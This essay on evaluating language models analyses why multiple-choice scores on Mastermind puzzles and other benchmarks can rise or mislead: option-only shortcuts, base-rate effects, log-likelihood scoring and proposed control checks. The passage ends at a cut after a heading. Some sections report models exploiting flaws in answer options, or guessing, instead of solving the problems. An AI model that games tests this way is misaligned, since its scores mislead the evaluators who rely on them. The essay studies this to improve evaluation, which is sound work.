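The simplest way to check whether the answer options give away the right answer is to remove the question. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) showed four open models only the lettered options and asked them to pick the right one. They used ARC, the general-knowledge benchmark MMLU, and HellaSwag, where the task is to choose the most sensible continuation of a scene. Always choosing the most common letter would be right about 25% of the time. The models did significantly better than that in 11 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark, and Meta's LLaMA-2 70B reached 58.5% on HellaSwag.

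Memorised answers probably don't explain this. When the prompt contained the question with four identical or empty options, only a model that remembered the correct letter could succeed, and scores stayed close to the baseline. On HellaSwag, style is a more likely cause, because people wrote the right continuations and a language model wrote the wrong ones. Mastermind has a similar flaw, since its right codes never repeat a colour and its distractors often do.

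*Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers* (Balepur, Desai and Rudinger, 2025) ran the same test on 12 newer models. GPT-5 got 55.7% on ARC without seeing the questions. On ARC and MMLU, the models did far better when they saw the question, so they weren't relying on the options alone. But on SuperGPQA, a set of graduate-level questions, GPT-5 Mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Command R gained little from seeing the question unless they also reasoned in writing.

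The models' written reasoning suggests how they chose answers without seeing the question. Given "car engine", "refrigerator", "frying pan" and "glass bottle", Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the car engine because it was the only item that didn't belong in a kitchen. The hidden question asked what would best demonstrate an exothermic reaction, so the car engine was correct. When Balepur and colleagues replaced it with a gas stove, also a correct answer, the model chose the glass bottle.

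At other times, models guessed the missing question and then answered it. When this led to the right option on ARC, the guess matched the meaning of the real question 83% of the time. Balepur and colleagues argue that success without the question isn't always a flaw, but they treat the written reasoning only as tentative evidence of how the models chose.

Training can find leaks that an ordinary model doesn't use. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, to pick the right option from the options alone, and then tested it on questions it hadn't seen in training:

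| Benchmark | Chance level | Accuracy without the question |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro, questions about images | 10% | 51% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag, a corrected part of HellaSwag | 25% | 93% |

One chemistry question in MMLU-Pro has ten options, nine of which end in the unit "J/K". The right answer is the tenth, a plain "0".

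These figures show how much the options alone reveal about the answer, but not how much models normally use that information. Before the extra training, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro without the questions. Chandak and colleagues point out that a model able to use such a shortcut may not use it when it can also see the question.

### Shortcuts that need all the options at once

Some of these shortcuts aren't available under log-likelihood scoring. If the prompt doesn't list the options, as seems to be the case in MastermindEval, the model scores each one without access to the others. It can't use the fact that three of them belong in a kitchen or infer a missing question from the set. It can respond only to features of a single option, such as an unusual length, a missing unit or a repeated colour.

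In 2024, Balepur and colleagues showed models one answer option at a time, without the question, and asked whether it was correct. If a model accepted m options and the right one was among them, it scored 1/m, as if it had guessed among those it accepted. On ARC and MMLU, models scored lower this way than when they saw the options together, so comparing options must have helped. But on HellaSwag, two of the models, Mixtral and Phi-2, did better with one option at a time.

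Scoring options separately therefore blocks some leaks but not others. In Mastermind, it would stop a model from picking the code that differs from each of the others in one position, but the model could still favor codes without repeats. Deleting the hints would be the equivalent of deleting the question.

### Do models solve the problems they get right by choosing?

Chandak and colleagues recommend a different test, which they call answer matching. The model gets the question without options and writes an answer, and a second model compares this with the reference answer. The second model only has to check whether the two answers mean the same thing, so it doesn't have to solve the problem.

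To compare ways of scoring, they used the hardest questions in MATH, a set of competition problems whose answers a program can check. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer in several formats and measured how well each format's marks agreed with whether its written answer was right. Their measure, Scott's π, is

$$\pi=\frac{P_o-P_e}{1-P_e},$$

where P_o is the share of questions on which the two sets of marks agree and P_e is the share expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

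| Scoring method | Agreement with the written answer (π) |
|---|---|
| Answer matching by a model with 1.7 billion parameters | 0.97 |
| Judging each option true or false separately | 0.43 |
| Choosing from listed options | 0.26 |
| Log-likelihood scoring, options not listed | 0.07 |

Results from log-likelihood scoring, the method used in MastermindEval, barely predicted which problems the model could solve in writing. This is only one model on one benchmark, and Chandak and colleagues suggest that the figure may be low because the model had no chance to reason before answering. Even so, a right choice was poor evidence that the model could produce the answer.

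We can't calculate the same figure for Mastermind, because Golde and colleagues published averages rather than results for each puzzle. Marking isn't a problem in Mastermind, since a written code is either right or wrong. With ordinary questions, marking can account for part of the gap between multiple-choice and written scores. In the video tests of *What Does Multiple Choice Actually Measure?* (2026), the advantage of multiple choice grew as the standard for accepting a written answer became stricter.

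Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown (2025), in *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters*, offer a way to allow for lucky guesses. Suppose that a model knows the answers it can write and guesses among k options for the rest. If it writes a share A_w correctly, it should choose correctly with probability A_w + (1 − A_w)/k. The excess over this is

$$E=A_c-\Big(A_w+\frac{1-A_w}{k}\Big),$$

where A_c is its actual accuracy at choosing. For Phi-4 with random distractors, this gives:

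| Size (c, n) | Wrote the code | Expected when choosing | Actually chose | Excess (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 4) | 50% | 63% | 44% | −19 points |
| (3, 5) | 12% | 34% | 50% | +16 points |
| (4, 6) | 3% | 27% | 67% | +40 points |

Guessing therefore explains less than half of Phi-4's score at (4, 6). The negative figure at (2, 4) probably reflects another difference between the tests. The models could presumably reason in writing before they wrote a code, but not before they chose one.

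Raman and colleagues call this excess "exploitation", but the formula doesn't distinguish between exploiting a flaw in the options and recognising the right answer for good reasons. Their experiments with 27 models give some reason to suspect exploitation when the options are visible. Multiple-choice scores tracked performance on written answers well if the models reasoned only before they saw the options. Large models that reasoned after seeing the options did significantly better on multiple choice than on written answers.

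### When writing the answer hides an ability

Psychologists who study children have long worried about the opposite mistake, underestimating a child's ability. A child may fail a test because the question is confusing or there is too much to remember. Infants of six to nine months look towards objects that someone names, well before they can say the words.

Hu and Frank (2024) apply this idea to models in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models*. They define "task demands" as challenges unrelated to the ability a test is meant to measure. In an arithmetic test, putting a sum in a story adds a task demand, but using bigger numbers doesn't, because it makes the arithmetic itself harder.

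They tested 13 pretrained-only models, with 1 to 70 billion parameters, in two comparisons. The first compared writing an answer with choosing one by log-likelihood, much as in Mastermind. In one task, the models had to find the pattern in a grid of digits and continue it. The other task used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer. For example, a chair and a coat cost $13 together, and the chair costs $10 more than the coat. The coat costs $1.50, but the tempting answer is $3.

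The second comparison was between asking a model about language and measuring its probabilities directly. For example, an evaluator can ask which of two sentences is more grammatical, or check which one the model assigns a higher probability. Hu and Frank also compared the probability of a passage's last word with the probability of that same word after a prompt that asked what word was likely to come next.

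The less demanding methods generally gave better results, and the gap tended to shrink as the models grew. This trend was statistically significant for the digit grids and both language tasks, but not for the puzzles with tempting answers. In the first comparison, the gap stayed roughly flat in the Pythia family of models. Hu and Frank also tested versions of another model, OLMo 7B, saved at different points in its training. On the digit grids, the model improved at choosing answers before it improved at writing them.

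In their view, a model's probabilities can contain knowledge that its written answers don't show, as in the invented example of a model that would choose "pink, green" but write "green, pink".

However, guessing weakens the comparison between writing and choosing. Hu and Frank measured the gap in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the raw accuracy and so includes lucky guesses. A model that knows nothing will sometimes guess the right option but will hardly ever write the right answer, so it will also have a large gap. As models improve, the gap can shrink just because they guess less.

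The smaller models' Mastermind scores aren't clear evidence of a hidden ability, because a model that guessed in both formats would have a log-odds gap of 3.7 in the (3, 5) puzzles with random distractors. The gap in these puzzles falls from 3.6 to 3.1 between Qwen-2.5 3B and 7B, from 2.8 to 2.6 between Llama-3.2 3B and Llama-3.1 8B, and from 4.0 to 2.0 between Phi-3.5-mini and Phi-4, which looks like Hu and Frank's pattern.

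The evidence from grammar is stronger, because guessing gives 50% with either method. *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models* (2023) first reported the contrast between the methods, and later work has mostly confirmed that it depends on model size. In *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) tested 21 open models. Those with fewer than 70 billion parameters did better when the evaluator compared probabilities, and larger ones did better when it asked them directly. The two methods often disagreed about individual sentences, although both were highly accurate, so they may draw on partly different knowledge.

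Chen and Jumelet (2026), in *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability*, extended the comparison to 101 languages. In the seven languages with the most text online, the advantage of measuring probabilities over asking the model fell from 23 percentage points in the smallest Gemma 3 chat model to 4 in the largest. Averaged over all the languages, the largest Gemma 4 chat model scored 6 points higher when asked than when its probabilities were measured. Model size doesn't fully explain the gap, since Llama 3 8B had a gap of 22 points and other model families with similar basic abilities had much smaller ones.

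*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) reports results for six chatbots that answered the same news questions with and without options. Without the options, accuracy fell by about 11% for Gemini 3 Pro and about 22% for GPT-4o-mini. This could mean that writing an answer is harder for weaker models. It could also mean that a model that finds less of the relevant news gains more from eliminating options.

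### Recognising a code is easier than finding it

A solver who never makes a mistake in checking whether a code fits all the hints can still do much better at choosing an answer than at writing one. For example, the solver might find codes only by trying them and have time for just three checks. On the multiple-choice test, this solver would always score 100%, because if none of the first three options fits, the fourth must be right.

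When the same solver has to write the answer, it can check three codes from the whole set and guess a fourth if all three fail. With N possible codes, its chance of success is 4/N, which is 25% at (2, 4), 3.2% at (3, 5) and 0.3% at (4, 6). On average, the eight models wrote the correct code 22%, 4% and 1% of the time. The resemblance is probably a coincidence, because individual models differed widely, but the calculation shows that written scores can fall sharply even when the ability to check a code stays the same.

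The hint-blind rule produces almost the same gap at (4, 6) without using the hints at all:

| Solver, (4, 6) with random distractors | Chooses the right code | Writes the right code |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect checker with three checks | 100% | 0.3% |
| Hint-blind rule | 66% | 0.3% |
| Phi-4 | 67% | 3% |

The perfect checker uses every hint, but it is as bad at writing the code as the hint-blind rule, which uses none. A large gap therefore doesn't show whether a model understood the hints.

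Chandak and colleagues argue that when a problem has only one right answer, anyone who can write that answer can also check a proposed one by comparing the two. Someone who can only check answers may have to check every possible one to find the right one, and in Mastermind the number of possible answers grows exponentially with the length of the code. A solver can avoid most of this search by deducing parts of the code from the hints, as o3-mini presumably did when it wrote nearly all the codes correctly.

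Real models seem to be limited by how well they check answers, as well as by how long they can search. On MATH and MMLU-Pro, Chandak and colleagues also had models judge each option separately, and gave credit only if the model accepted the right one and rejected all the others. The models scored about as low on this as they did when writing the answer themselves, and much higher when they could choose from a list. Much of the benefit of choosing from a list therefore came from the guarantee that one of the options was right.

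Whether searching for the code counts as a task demand depends on what we want to measure. If we want to measure the ability to check codes against hints, the search is an extra burden and the written test is unfair. But Golde and colleagues designed their written test to measure deduction, which includes finding the code, so a low score there isn't just an effect of the format.

### Why extra demands don't explain the rise

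The extra demands of writing an answer can explain why a model writes fewer right answers than it chooses, but they can't by themselves explain why it chooses better as the puzzles grow. Suppose a model could solve 60% of small puzzles, 50% of medium ones and 40% of large ones, but having to write the answer halved its score. It would write 30%, 25% and 20% of the codes correctly. Letting it choose would remove the extra demand and restore its scores to 60%, 50% and 40%, which still fall as the puzzles grow.

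For scores to rise, choosing itself would have to become easier. Most of what we know about the bigger puzzles suggests it gets harder, because the model has to read more hints and score longer codes, still without writing any steps. But the wrong options can become easier to reject, either because they contradict more hints or because more of them repeat a colour. Neither change is related to the demands of writing.

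Hu and Frank's finding doesn't predict the rise in Mastermind either. They found that the gap shrinks as models get bigger, but the rise happens when the same model is given bigger puzzles.

With random distractors at (2, 4), Phi-4 scored 6 points lower when choosing an answer than when writing one. At (4, 6), it scored 64 points higher when choosing, a change of 70 points. Growing demands could explain the 47-point fall in its written score, but not the 23-point rise in its multiple-choice score. For the smallest model, Qwen-2.5 (R1) 1.5B, the gap grew by 42 points, and 35 of those came from a higher multiple-choice score.

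## In which other tests do scores hold up or rise as problems get harder?

Few other tests show anything like the steady rise in Mastermind. Scores usually fall as problems get bigger, and where they hold up or rise, better reasoning is seldom the best explanation. In yes/no tasks, the share of problems with the answer "yes" can change with size, so a model that favours the more common answer gains points. In other tests, problems count as hard because people struggle with them or because they have more parts, but they may be no harder for a model. The extra text in a bigger problem may also help the model, but there is little evidence for this.

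### The usual pattern is a fall

A longer problem gives a model more chances to make a mistake. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and any mistake makes the answer wrong, it solves an n-step problem with probability $p^n$. In the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. Five disks take at least 31 moves and eight take at least 255. A model that got 99% of its moves right would solve the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time and the eight-disk puzzle 8% of the time.

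In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) had models write out full solutions to the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning at length, solved nearly all the five-disk puzzles and began to fail at eight disks. The accuracy of every reasoning model they tested eventually fell to about zero as the puzzles grew.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet also failed a river-crossing puzzle that takes only 11 moves, so the number of steps wasn't the only thing that mattered. It may have failed because the web contains fewer examples of that puzzle. Critics found flaws in the experiment, including unsolvable puzzles and possibly a failure to account for limits on answer length. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) note these criticisms in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, but they saw the same downward trend in their own tasks. Within five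 attempts, GPT-4o could always count the occurrences of one word in a short paragraph, but it could do so for six words in a longer paragraph only 30% of the time.

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the best models of late 2026 can probably solve much bigger problems before they fail.

Two of Malek and colleagues' tasks had four answer options, as in Mastermind. One asked which of four sets of true and false values made a logical formula true, and the other asked for the negation of a formula. Models looked for quick ways to eliminate options, but these worked only on smaller problems. A multiple-choice format therefore isn't enough to make scores rise, because a shortcut also has to work better as problems grow.

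### When "yes" becomes the usual answer

In a yes/no task, a shortcut can start to work better just because one answer becomes more common. For example, a graph is a set of points, called nodes, and lines between them, called edges. It contains a cycle if someone can follow its edges back to the starting point without using any edge twice. Suppose that a program draws random graphs by tossing a coin for each pair of nodes to decide whether to join them. The chance of a cycle rises quickly with the number of nodes:

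| Nodes | Possible graphs | Graphs with a cycle | Score for always answering "yes" | Score for always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | 87.5% |
| 4 | 64 | 26 | 41% | 59% |
| 5 | 1,024 | 733 | 72% | 28% |
| 6 | 32,768 | 29,836 | 91% | 9% |
| 7 | 2,097,152 | 2,060,191 | 98% | 2% |

A model that always answered "yes" would look hopeless on the smallest graphs and almost perfect on the largest, without reading any of them.

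A score can even rise while a model gets worse at both kinds of problem. If a share s of the problems have the answer "yes", the accuracy is

$$A=s\,a_{\text{yes}}+(1-s)\,a_{\text{no}},$$

where the two values of a are the model's accuracy on "yes" problems and on "no" problems. Take an invented model that gets 95% of the "yes" problems and 40% of the "no" problems right with four nodes, but only 90% and 20% with six. Its overall accuracy still rises:

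$$\text{four nodes: } 0.41\times0.95+0.59\times0.40=0.63$$

$$\text{six nodes: } 0.91\times0.90+0.09\times0.20=0.84$$

Fatemi, Halcrow and Perozzi (2023), in *Talk like a Graph*, found this kind of leaning when they asked PaLM 62B, an early Google model, whether graphs contained a cycle. About 82% of their random graphs did, so always answering "yes" would have scored about 82%. PaLM averaged 76%. They also tested it on paths, which join the nodes in a single line; stars, which join one central node to all the others; and complete graphs, which join every pair of nodes.

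| Graph | Does it have a cycle? | Accuracy: "Is there a cycle?" | Accuracy: "Is there an edge between these two nodes?" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Path | never | 5.9% | 60.9% |
| Star | never | 8.1% | 58.0% |
| Complete | always | 91.7% | 19.8% |

With ten nodes, a path has nine edges and a complete graph has 45, so the prompt for a complete graph is much longer. PaLM scored 86 points higher on complete graphs than on paths on the cycle question, but 41 points lower on the edge question. Fatemi and colleagues attribute this to PaLM's bias toward treating graphs as having cycles and any two nodes as unconnected. When they added worked examples to the prompt, its cycle score rose to 19.7% on paths and fell to 69.3% on complete graphs.

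These results compare graphs of different shapes, not different sizes, so they show how scores could rise with difficulty but aren't an example of it. The weakness was also temporary. *Rethinking and Benchmarking Large Language Models for Graph Reasoning* (2025) reports that GPT-4o-mini scored 92.6% on the cycle question and that the paper's proposed method scored 99.0%.

### When "no" becomes the usual answer

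Solving a 3-SAT problem means deciding whether any choice of true and false values for the variables satisfies every clause in a list. A clause might be "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and each one rules out one in eight of the possible choices. With 75 variables and 3.5 clauses per variable, a random problem has more than 20 million solutions on average. With 5.5 clauses per variable, the average is about 0.05, so at most 5% of the problems have a solution. A model that always answered "unsatisfiable" would score about 0% on the first set of problems and at least 95% on the second.

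*Satisfiability Solving with LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2026) tested models on 320 random problems at each of five ratios between 3.5 and 5.5. Most models had the opposite tendency and usually answered "satisfiable" at every ratio, so their accuracy fell from nearly 100% to nearly 0% as the ratio rose. OpenAI's o1 answered "unsatisfiable" more often than the others, and it did worse than most models at a ratio of 3.5 but much better than most at 5.0 and above.

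More clauses don't always make a 3-SAT problem harder. Conventional solvers have to try the most possibilities when the ratio of clauses to variables is about 4.26. This is close to the ratio at which random problems are equally likely to have a solution or not, which *Have Large Language Models Learned to Reason?* (2025) puts at 4.267. *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024) describes the problems on both sides of this point as easy. With few clauses, many choices work, and with many clauses, contradictions are easy to find. If a model's accuracy rose between ratios of 4.3 and 5.5, the problems might have become easier, or the model might have benefited from a habit of answering "unsatisfiable".

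The number of variables is a better measure of size. When Zhang and colleagues used only unsatisfiable problems with low ratios, the models recognised fewer of them as the number of variables grew, with sharp drops from 25 variables on. They also tested pairs of nearly identical problems in which only one had a solution. GPT-5 judged both correctly in 79% of pairs with 25 variables and 35% with 50, although only about a fifth of the larger runs finished. GPT-5 came out in 2025, so the best current models may do considerably better. But the models in this study didn't do better on larger problems once the mix of answers stayed the same.

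### When the model's habit changes with size

A model's preferred answer can also change as problems get longer. *RELIC* (Petty, Hu et al., 2026) gave eight models an artificial grammar and a string of up to 50 symbols, and asked whether the grammar could generate the string. GPT-4.1 nano and GPT-4.1 mini answered "yes" more often as the strings got longer, and almost every time at 50 symbols. So they must have scored nearly 100% on the longest strings that the grammar could generate. Someone who tested only those strings might think the models were good at long problems.

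Petty and colleagues avoided this mistake by giving "yes" and "no" strings equal weight, so that guessing scores 50%. Measured this way, accuracy fell towards 50% as the strings got longer. The best model, o3, averaged 70.4% over all lengths.

Without the equal weighting, an uneven mix of "yes" and "no" answers could have distorted the scores. Petty and colleagues wanted ten "yes" strings and ten "no" strings of each length for every grammar, but some grammars can't generate ten strings of a given length. If a grammar generates none, "no" is always right at that length. The overall imbalance was probably small, because most grammars had more than 900 of the intended 1,000 strings, so no more than 56% of their answers would be "no".

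The models' written reasoning also changed as the strings got longer. The GPT-4.1 models often tried to derive short strings from the rules, but with longer ones they increasingly guessed from clues such as the string's length. GPT-5 classified the answers as using rules or guesses, and it agreed with the majority of human judges on 83% of a sample of 62 answers. The amount of text the models wrote also peaked early and then declined, although longer strings take more steps to solve properly. This is good evidence that models can shift from working out answers to guessing as problems grow, which would give their preferences more influence over their scores.

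Mastermind scores may rise for a similar reason. A model that prefers codes without repeated colours picks the right option more often in bigger puzzles, just as a model that prefers "yes" does better on bigger graphs.

### Does extra text help?

Bigger problems usually come with more text, which might contain useful clues. This seems most plausible in non-monotonic logic, where new information can overturn a reasonable conclusion. Someone who hears that Tweety is a bird may conclude that Tweety can fly, then withdraw that conclusion after learning that Tweety is a penguin. More background could make the intended conclusion clearer.

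*Multi-LogiEval* (2024) tested this kind of logic along with propositional and first-order logic, in which new information never overturns a valid conclusion. Average accuracy across all three fell from about 68% on one-step problems to about 43% on five-step problems, so any benefit from the extra text was too small or too limited to prevent the overall fall. Accuracy could still have risen in one of the three kinds of logic.

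Fatemi and colleagues changed the text without changing the problem by describing some connected people as colleagues, spouses or neighbours, for example, instead of calling them all friends. A small PaLM 2 model's score on the cycle question rose from 65.2% to 84.4%. They suggest that the varied wording gave the model more information and looked more like its training text. But the type of relationship doesn't affect whether a graph contains a cycle. Always answering "yes" would have scored about 82% if the mix of graphs was the same as before, so the model may have answered "yes" more often. Its scores on the other five tasks changed by three points or less. When the prompt included worked examples, the varied wording lowered the cycle score slightly, from 77.4% to 74.4%.

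Extra text can also cause mistakes. When Malek and colleagues added irrelevant sentences to arithmetic problems, models sometimes overlooked the statements needed to solve them.

The clarity of a text may matter more than the amount of text. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) groups its texts by density, the number of causal links relative to the number of things described. The scores combine the share of a model's proposed links that were right with the share of the real links it found, and a perfect score is 1.

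| Model | Sparse (248 texts) | Moderate (34 texts) | Dense (10 texts) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.54 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| GPT 5.2 | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.51 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.33 |

Claude and GPT hardly changed, Gemini got worse and Llama got slightly better. With only ten dense texts, small differences in the last column could easily be due to chance. The paper concludes that density has little effect on difficulty compared with how explicit the links in a text are. Density therefore seems to be a poor measure of difficulty for this task, which would explain why the scores mostly held up.

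### When people and models find different things hard

Difficulty labels that come from people can mislead in the same way. One example is *SciEx* (2024), a collection of university exam questions that call for written answers. *Knockout LLM Assessment* (Sandan, Dinh and Niehues, 2025) reports the *SciEx* finding that models can do worse on easy questions, perhaps because they lack course-specific knowledge. *SciEx* acknowledges that the students had studied the course material for the exam and the models hadn't, so a question can be easy for students just because the lecturer recently covered the answer.

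Sandan and colleagues also found that when models marked the exam answers, the models' marks agreed better with experts' marks on hard questions than on easy ones. They again suggest missing course knowledge as the cause, and the marks for easy questions improved when a model could compare several answers. The difference may also be partly statistical, because they measured agreement by correlation, which tends to be low when most answers deserve similar marks, as they might on an easy question.

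Models have also scored higher on the mathematics competition that may have been the harder of two. Shojaee and colleagues note that people scored higher on the 2025 AIME, an American competition for school students, than on the 2024 one. The models they tested did worse on the 2025 problems, which they were less likely to have seen in training.

Malek and colleagues tested the effect of familiarity more directly by making famous puzzles trivial. One puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons, and when two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. The problem is to work out whether they could all end up the same colour. They couldn't, because each meeting changes the difference between any two colour counts by 0 or 3. For all the chameleons to end up maroon, the purple and yellow counts must both reach zero, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3.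 The same reasoning applies to the other colours, and none of the starting differences (2, 2 and 4) is a multiple of 3.

The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one, and they all turn maroon. Models did well on the original puzzles but tended to fail on the 97 altered ones, often because they reused the original reasoning. When Malek and colleagues kept the easy logic but changed the story, for example from chameleons to football fans, every model did better than on the altered puzzles. The models could evidently handle the logic, so their memory of the famous puzzle must have caused at least some of the failures.

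Familiarity is unlikely to explain much of the rise in multiple-choice scores in Mastermind. It could have helped at (4, 6), the size of the standard game, because people have probably written more about that size than about the smaller ones. But the models almost never wrote the right code at (4, 6), and their multiple-choice scores had already risen at (3, 5), which isn't a standard size.

### When added complexity stops mattering

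A test can also add complexity that a model can mostly ignore. *mSCoRe* (Ngo, Dernoncourt and Nguyen, 2025) starts with multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and makes them more complex in six stages. Each stage adds background, a wrong option and a reasoning step that rules out that option. The table shows accuracy in per cent.

| Model and type of question | Level 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
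|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, general | 80.5 | 70.0 | 72.5 | 71.5 | 72.0 | 70.0 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general | 78.5 | 75.0 | 69.0 | 70.0 | 68.5 | 68.5 | 69.0 |
| DeepSeek R1-8B, social | 64.5 | 59.3 | 58.5 | 56.8 | 59.3 | 59.8 | 61.5 |

Scores fall mostly in the first two stages and then level off. R1-8B gains almost five points between levels 3 and 6, but there are only 400 social questions at each level, so this could be chance. Lucky guesses can't explain why the scores level off, because each new option makes a random guess less likely to succeed.

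Ngo and colleagues suspect that the multiple-choice format limits how hard the questions can get. This is plausible because the right answer keeps roughly the same meaning at every level, and a model that recognises it doesn't need to eliminate the others one by one. The reference solutions got longer at each level, but o1's written reasoning stayed at about three steps, which supports this explanation. So some of the complexity may exist only in the reference solutions.

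### Inverse scaling is a different effect

Inverse scaling means that larger models do worse than smaller ones on the same problems, whereas the rise in Mastermind scores appears when the same model gets larger problems. The two effects can occur together. Qwen-2.5 (R1) 7B chose the right code less often than its 1.5B version at every puzzle size, but both models' scores rose as the puzzles grew.

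Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for inverse scaling in 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters. On 115 of 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks, the small models beat the large ones by an average of 28.4 percentage points. Hakim attributes this to the large models' needlessly long answers, whose extra length introduces mistakes. When seven of the models answered these problems again, the large ones trailed by 44.2 points with the usual prompt and by 14.8 with a prompt that required brief answers. With brief answers, the large models overtook the small ones on the mathematics and science problems, but the gap grew slightly in reading comprehension.

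Hakim probably overestimates the benefit of brevity, because the 115 problems were ones on which large models had done badly with the original prompt. Almost any new prompt would have changed some of their answers, and on problems like these a changed answer is more likely to be an improvement. Long-winded answers also can't explain the rise in Mastermind, because the model doesn't write anything under log-likelihood scoring.

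## How can an evaluator find out what is causing the rise?

An evaluator can change one feature of the puzzles at a time and check whether scores still rise with size. The most informative change is to rewrite the feedback so that a different option becomes right, because a model that ignores the feedback will keep choosing the same option. Golde and colleagues ran only one of the eight checks below, the free-answer version, so the predictions for the other seven are calculations. The checks should be easy to run because the puzzles, the code and all eight models are available to download.

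The checks have to distinguish between four explanations. A model may tend to choose codes without repeats, or it may copy colours from the guesses without using the feedback. It may make only weak use of the hints but still reject more wrong options in bigger puzzles, because those options contradict more hints. Or it may get better at deduction as the puzzles grow.

### Start with rules that need no model

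The easiest check is to apply simple rules to the published puzzles and see whether the rules' scores rise too. Scores do rise for two such rules, the hint-blind rule and picking the option that shares the most colours with the first guess.

A third baseline is an n-gram model, which finds earlier occurrences of the last few words and predicts what followed them. Applied to the puzzle text, it would favour options that repeat pairs of neighbouring colours from the guesses, such as "purple, red" from "pink, purple, red, blue". At (4, 6), the right code shares about 0.29 such pairs with the first guess on average, and a random distractor shares about 0.25, so this baseline should barely beat chance. The actual scores are far higher, which counts against pair-copying as the explanation.

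*Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (Gupta, Sanders and Solar-Lezama, 2025) shows how much a baseline can change the interpretation of a score. The paper tested models on randomly generated languages, each defined by a three-state machine that accepts some strings and rejects others. In one task, a model saw 30 symbols, with a label after each of the first 29 saying whether the string so far belonged to the language, and had to supply the last label. In the other, it saw 30 valid strings and had to complete a new one.

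| Method | Last label | Completing a string |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same label, or a random completion | 68.9% | 53.3% |
| 2-gram model | 74.5% | 83.3% |
| 4-gram model | 91.1% | 89.6% |
| 6-gram model | 93.5% | 91.7% |
| Best language model | 88.7% (Qwen-2.5 7B) | 82.8% (Claude 3.5 Sonnet) |
| GPT-5 | 83.6% | 77.9% |

A score of 88.7% is less impressive than it looks because matching the last few characters scores higher. However, the prompts used for this table didn't explain where the strings came from. When the prompt described the three-state machine and asked for step-by-step reasoning, GPT-5 got 96.7% of the last labels right and beat every n-gram model. A model that loses to a baseline may therefore still have the ability being tested. Nor do equal scores prove that a model follows the same rule as the baseline.

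An evaluator can get better evidence without new puzzles by splitting a model's answers by the number of repeat-free options. All four options are repeat-free in about 2% of the (4, 6) puzzles with random distractors, or about 770 puzzles. On these, the accuracy of a model that relies on repeats should fall to 25%.

### Delete the hints, or borrow another puzzle's

The next check is to score the same options after a prompt that lists the colours but contains no guesses or feedback. A model that is biased towards repeat-free codes should produce much the same rising curve. A model that only uses the feedback or copies from the guesses should fall to 25% at every size.

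In *Surface Form Competition*, Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) used a similar baseline to check whether models were using the question at all. On HellaSwag, they scored each continuation without showing the model the scene it was meant to continue. The 2.7-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 still got 31.1% right and the 175-billion-parameter version got 43.5%, compared with 25% for guessing.

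Deleting the hints can give misleading results because the prompt becomes a deduction puzzle with nothing to deduce from. A model that normally uses hints may then fall back on its preferences for certain options. If the curve keeps its shape, the model can produce it without hints, but it may still have used them when they were there. Comparing the model's choices puzzle by puzzle helps. If it picks the same wrong options with and without the hints, the hints probably had little influence.

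An evaluator can separate copying from deduction by deleting the feedback and keeping the guesses. Copying should still work without the feedback, but deduction shouldn't. The guesses alone still contain some information, though. The program used earlier feedback to choose each later guess, often picking a code that was still possible, so later guesses tend to resemble the answer.

The evaluator can replace a puzzle's hints with those of another puzzle of the same size, which keeps the prompt looking normal. The evaluator renames the colours to match and leaves out any puzzle where a borrowed guess is among the options. This doesn't change the hint-blind rule's score, but the score of a solver who counts colours in the first hint drops from 49% to about 27% at (2, 4) and from 61% to about 32% at (4, 6).

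That solver stays above 25% because the borrowed hints also describe a code without repeats. At (4, 6) the right code fits the colour count of a borrowed first hint 45% of the time, compared with 34% for a random distractor. A model that relies entirely on hints could therefore still show a small rise after the swap.

Any edit would change some of the model's choices. *perturber* (2026), a tool for making small changes to prompts, gives examples from the science benchmark ARC in which a typo or a doubled space in the question turned a right answer wrong, even though the options stayed the same. Average accuracy can hide such changes because other answers change from wrong to right. An evaluator should first measure how often a doubled space changes the model's choice in Mastermind. Only changes beyond that rate are evidence that the model was using the hints.

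### Rebuild the wrong options

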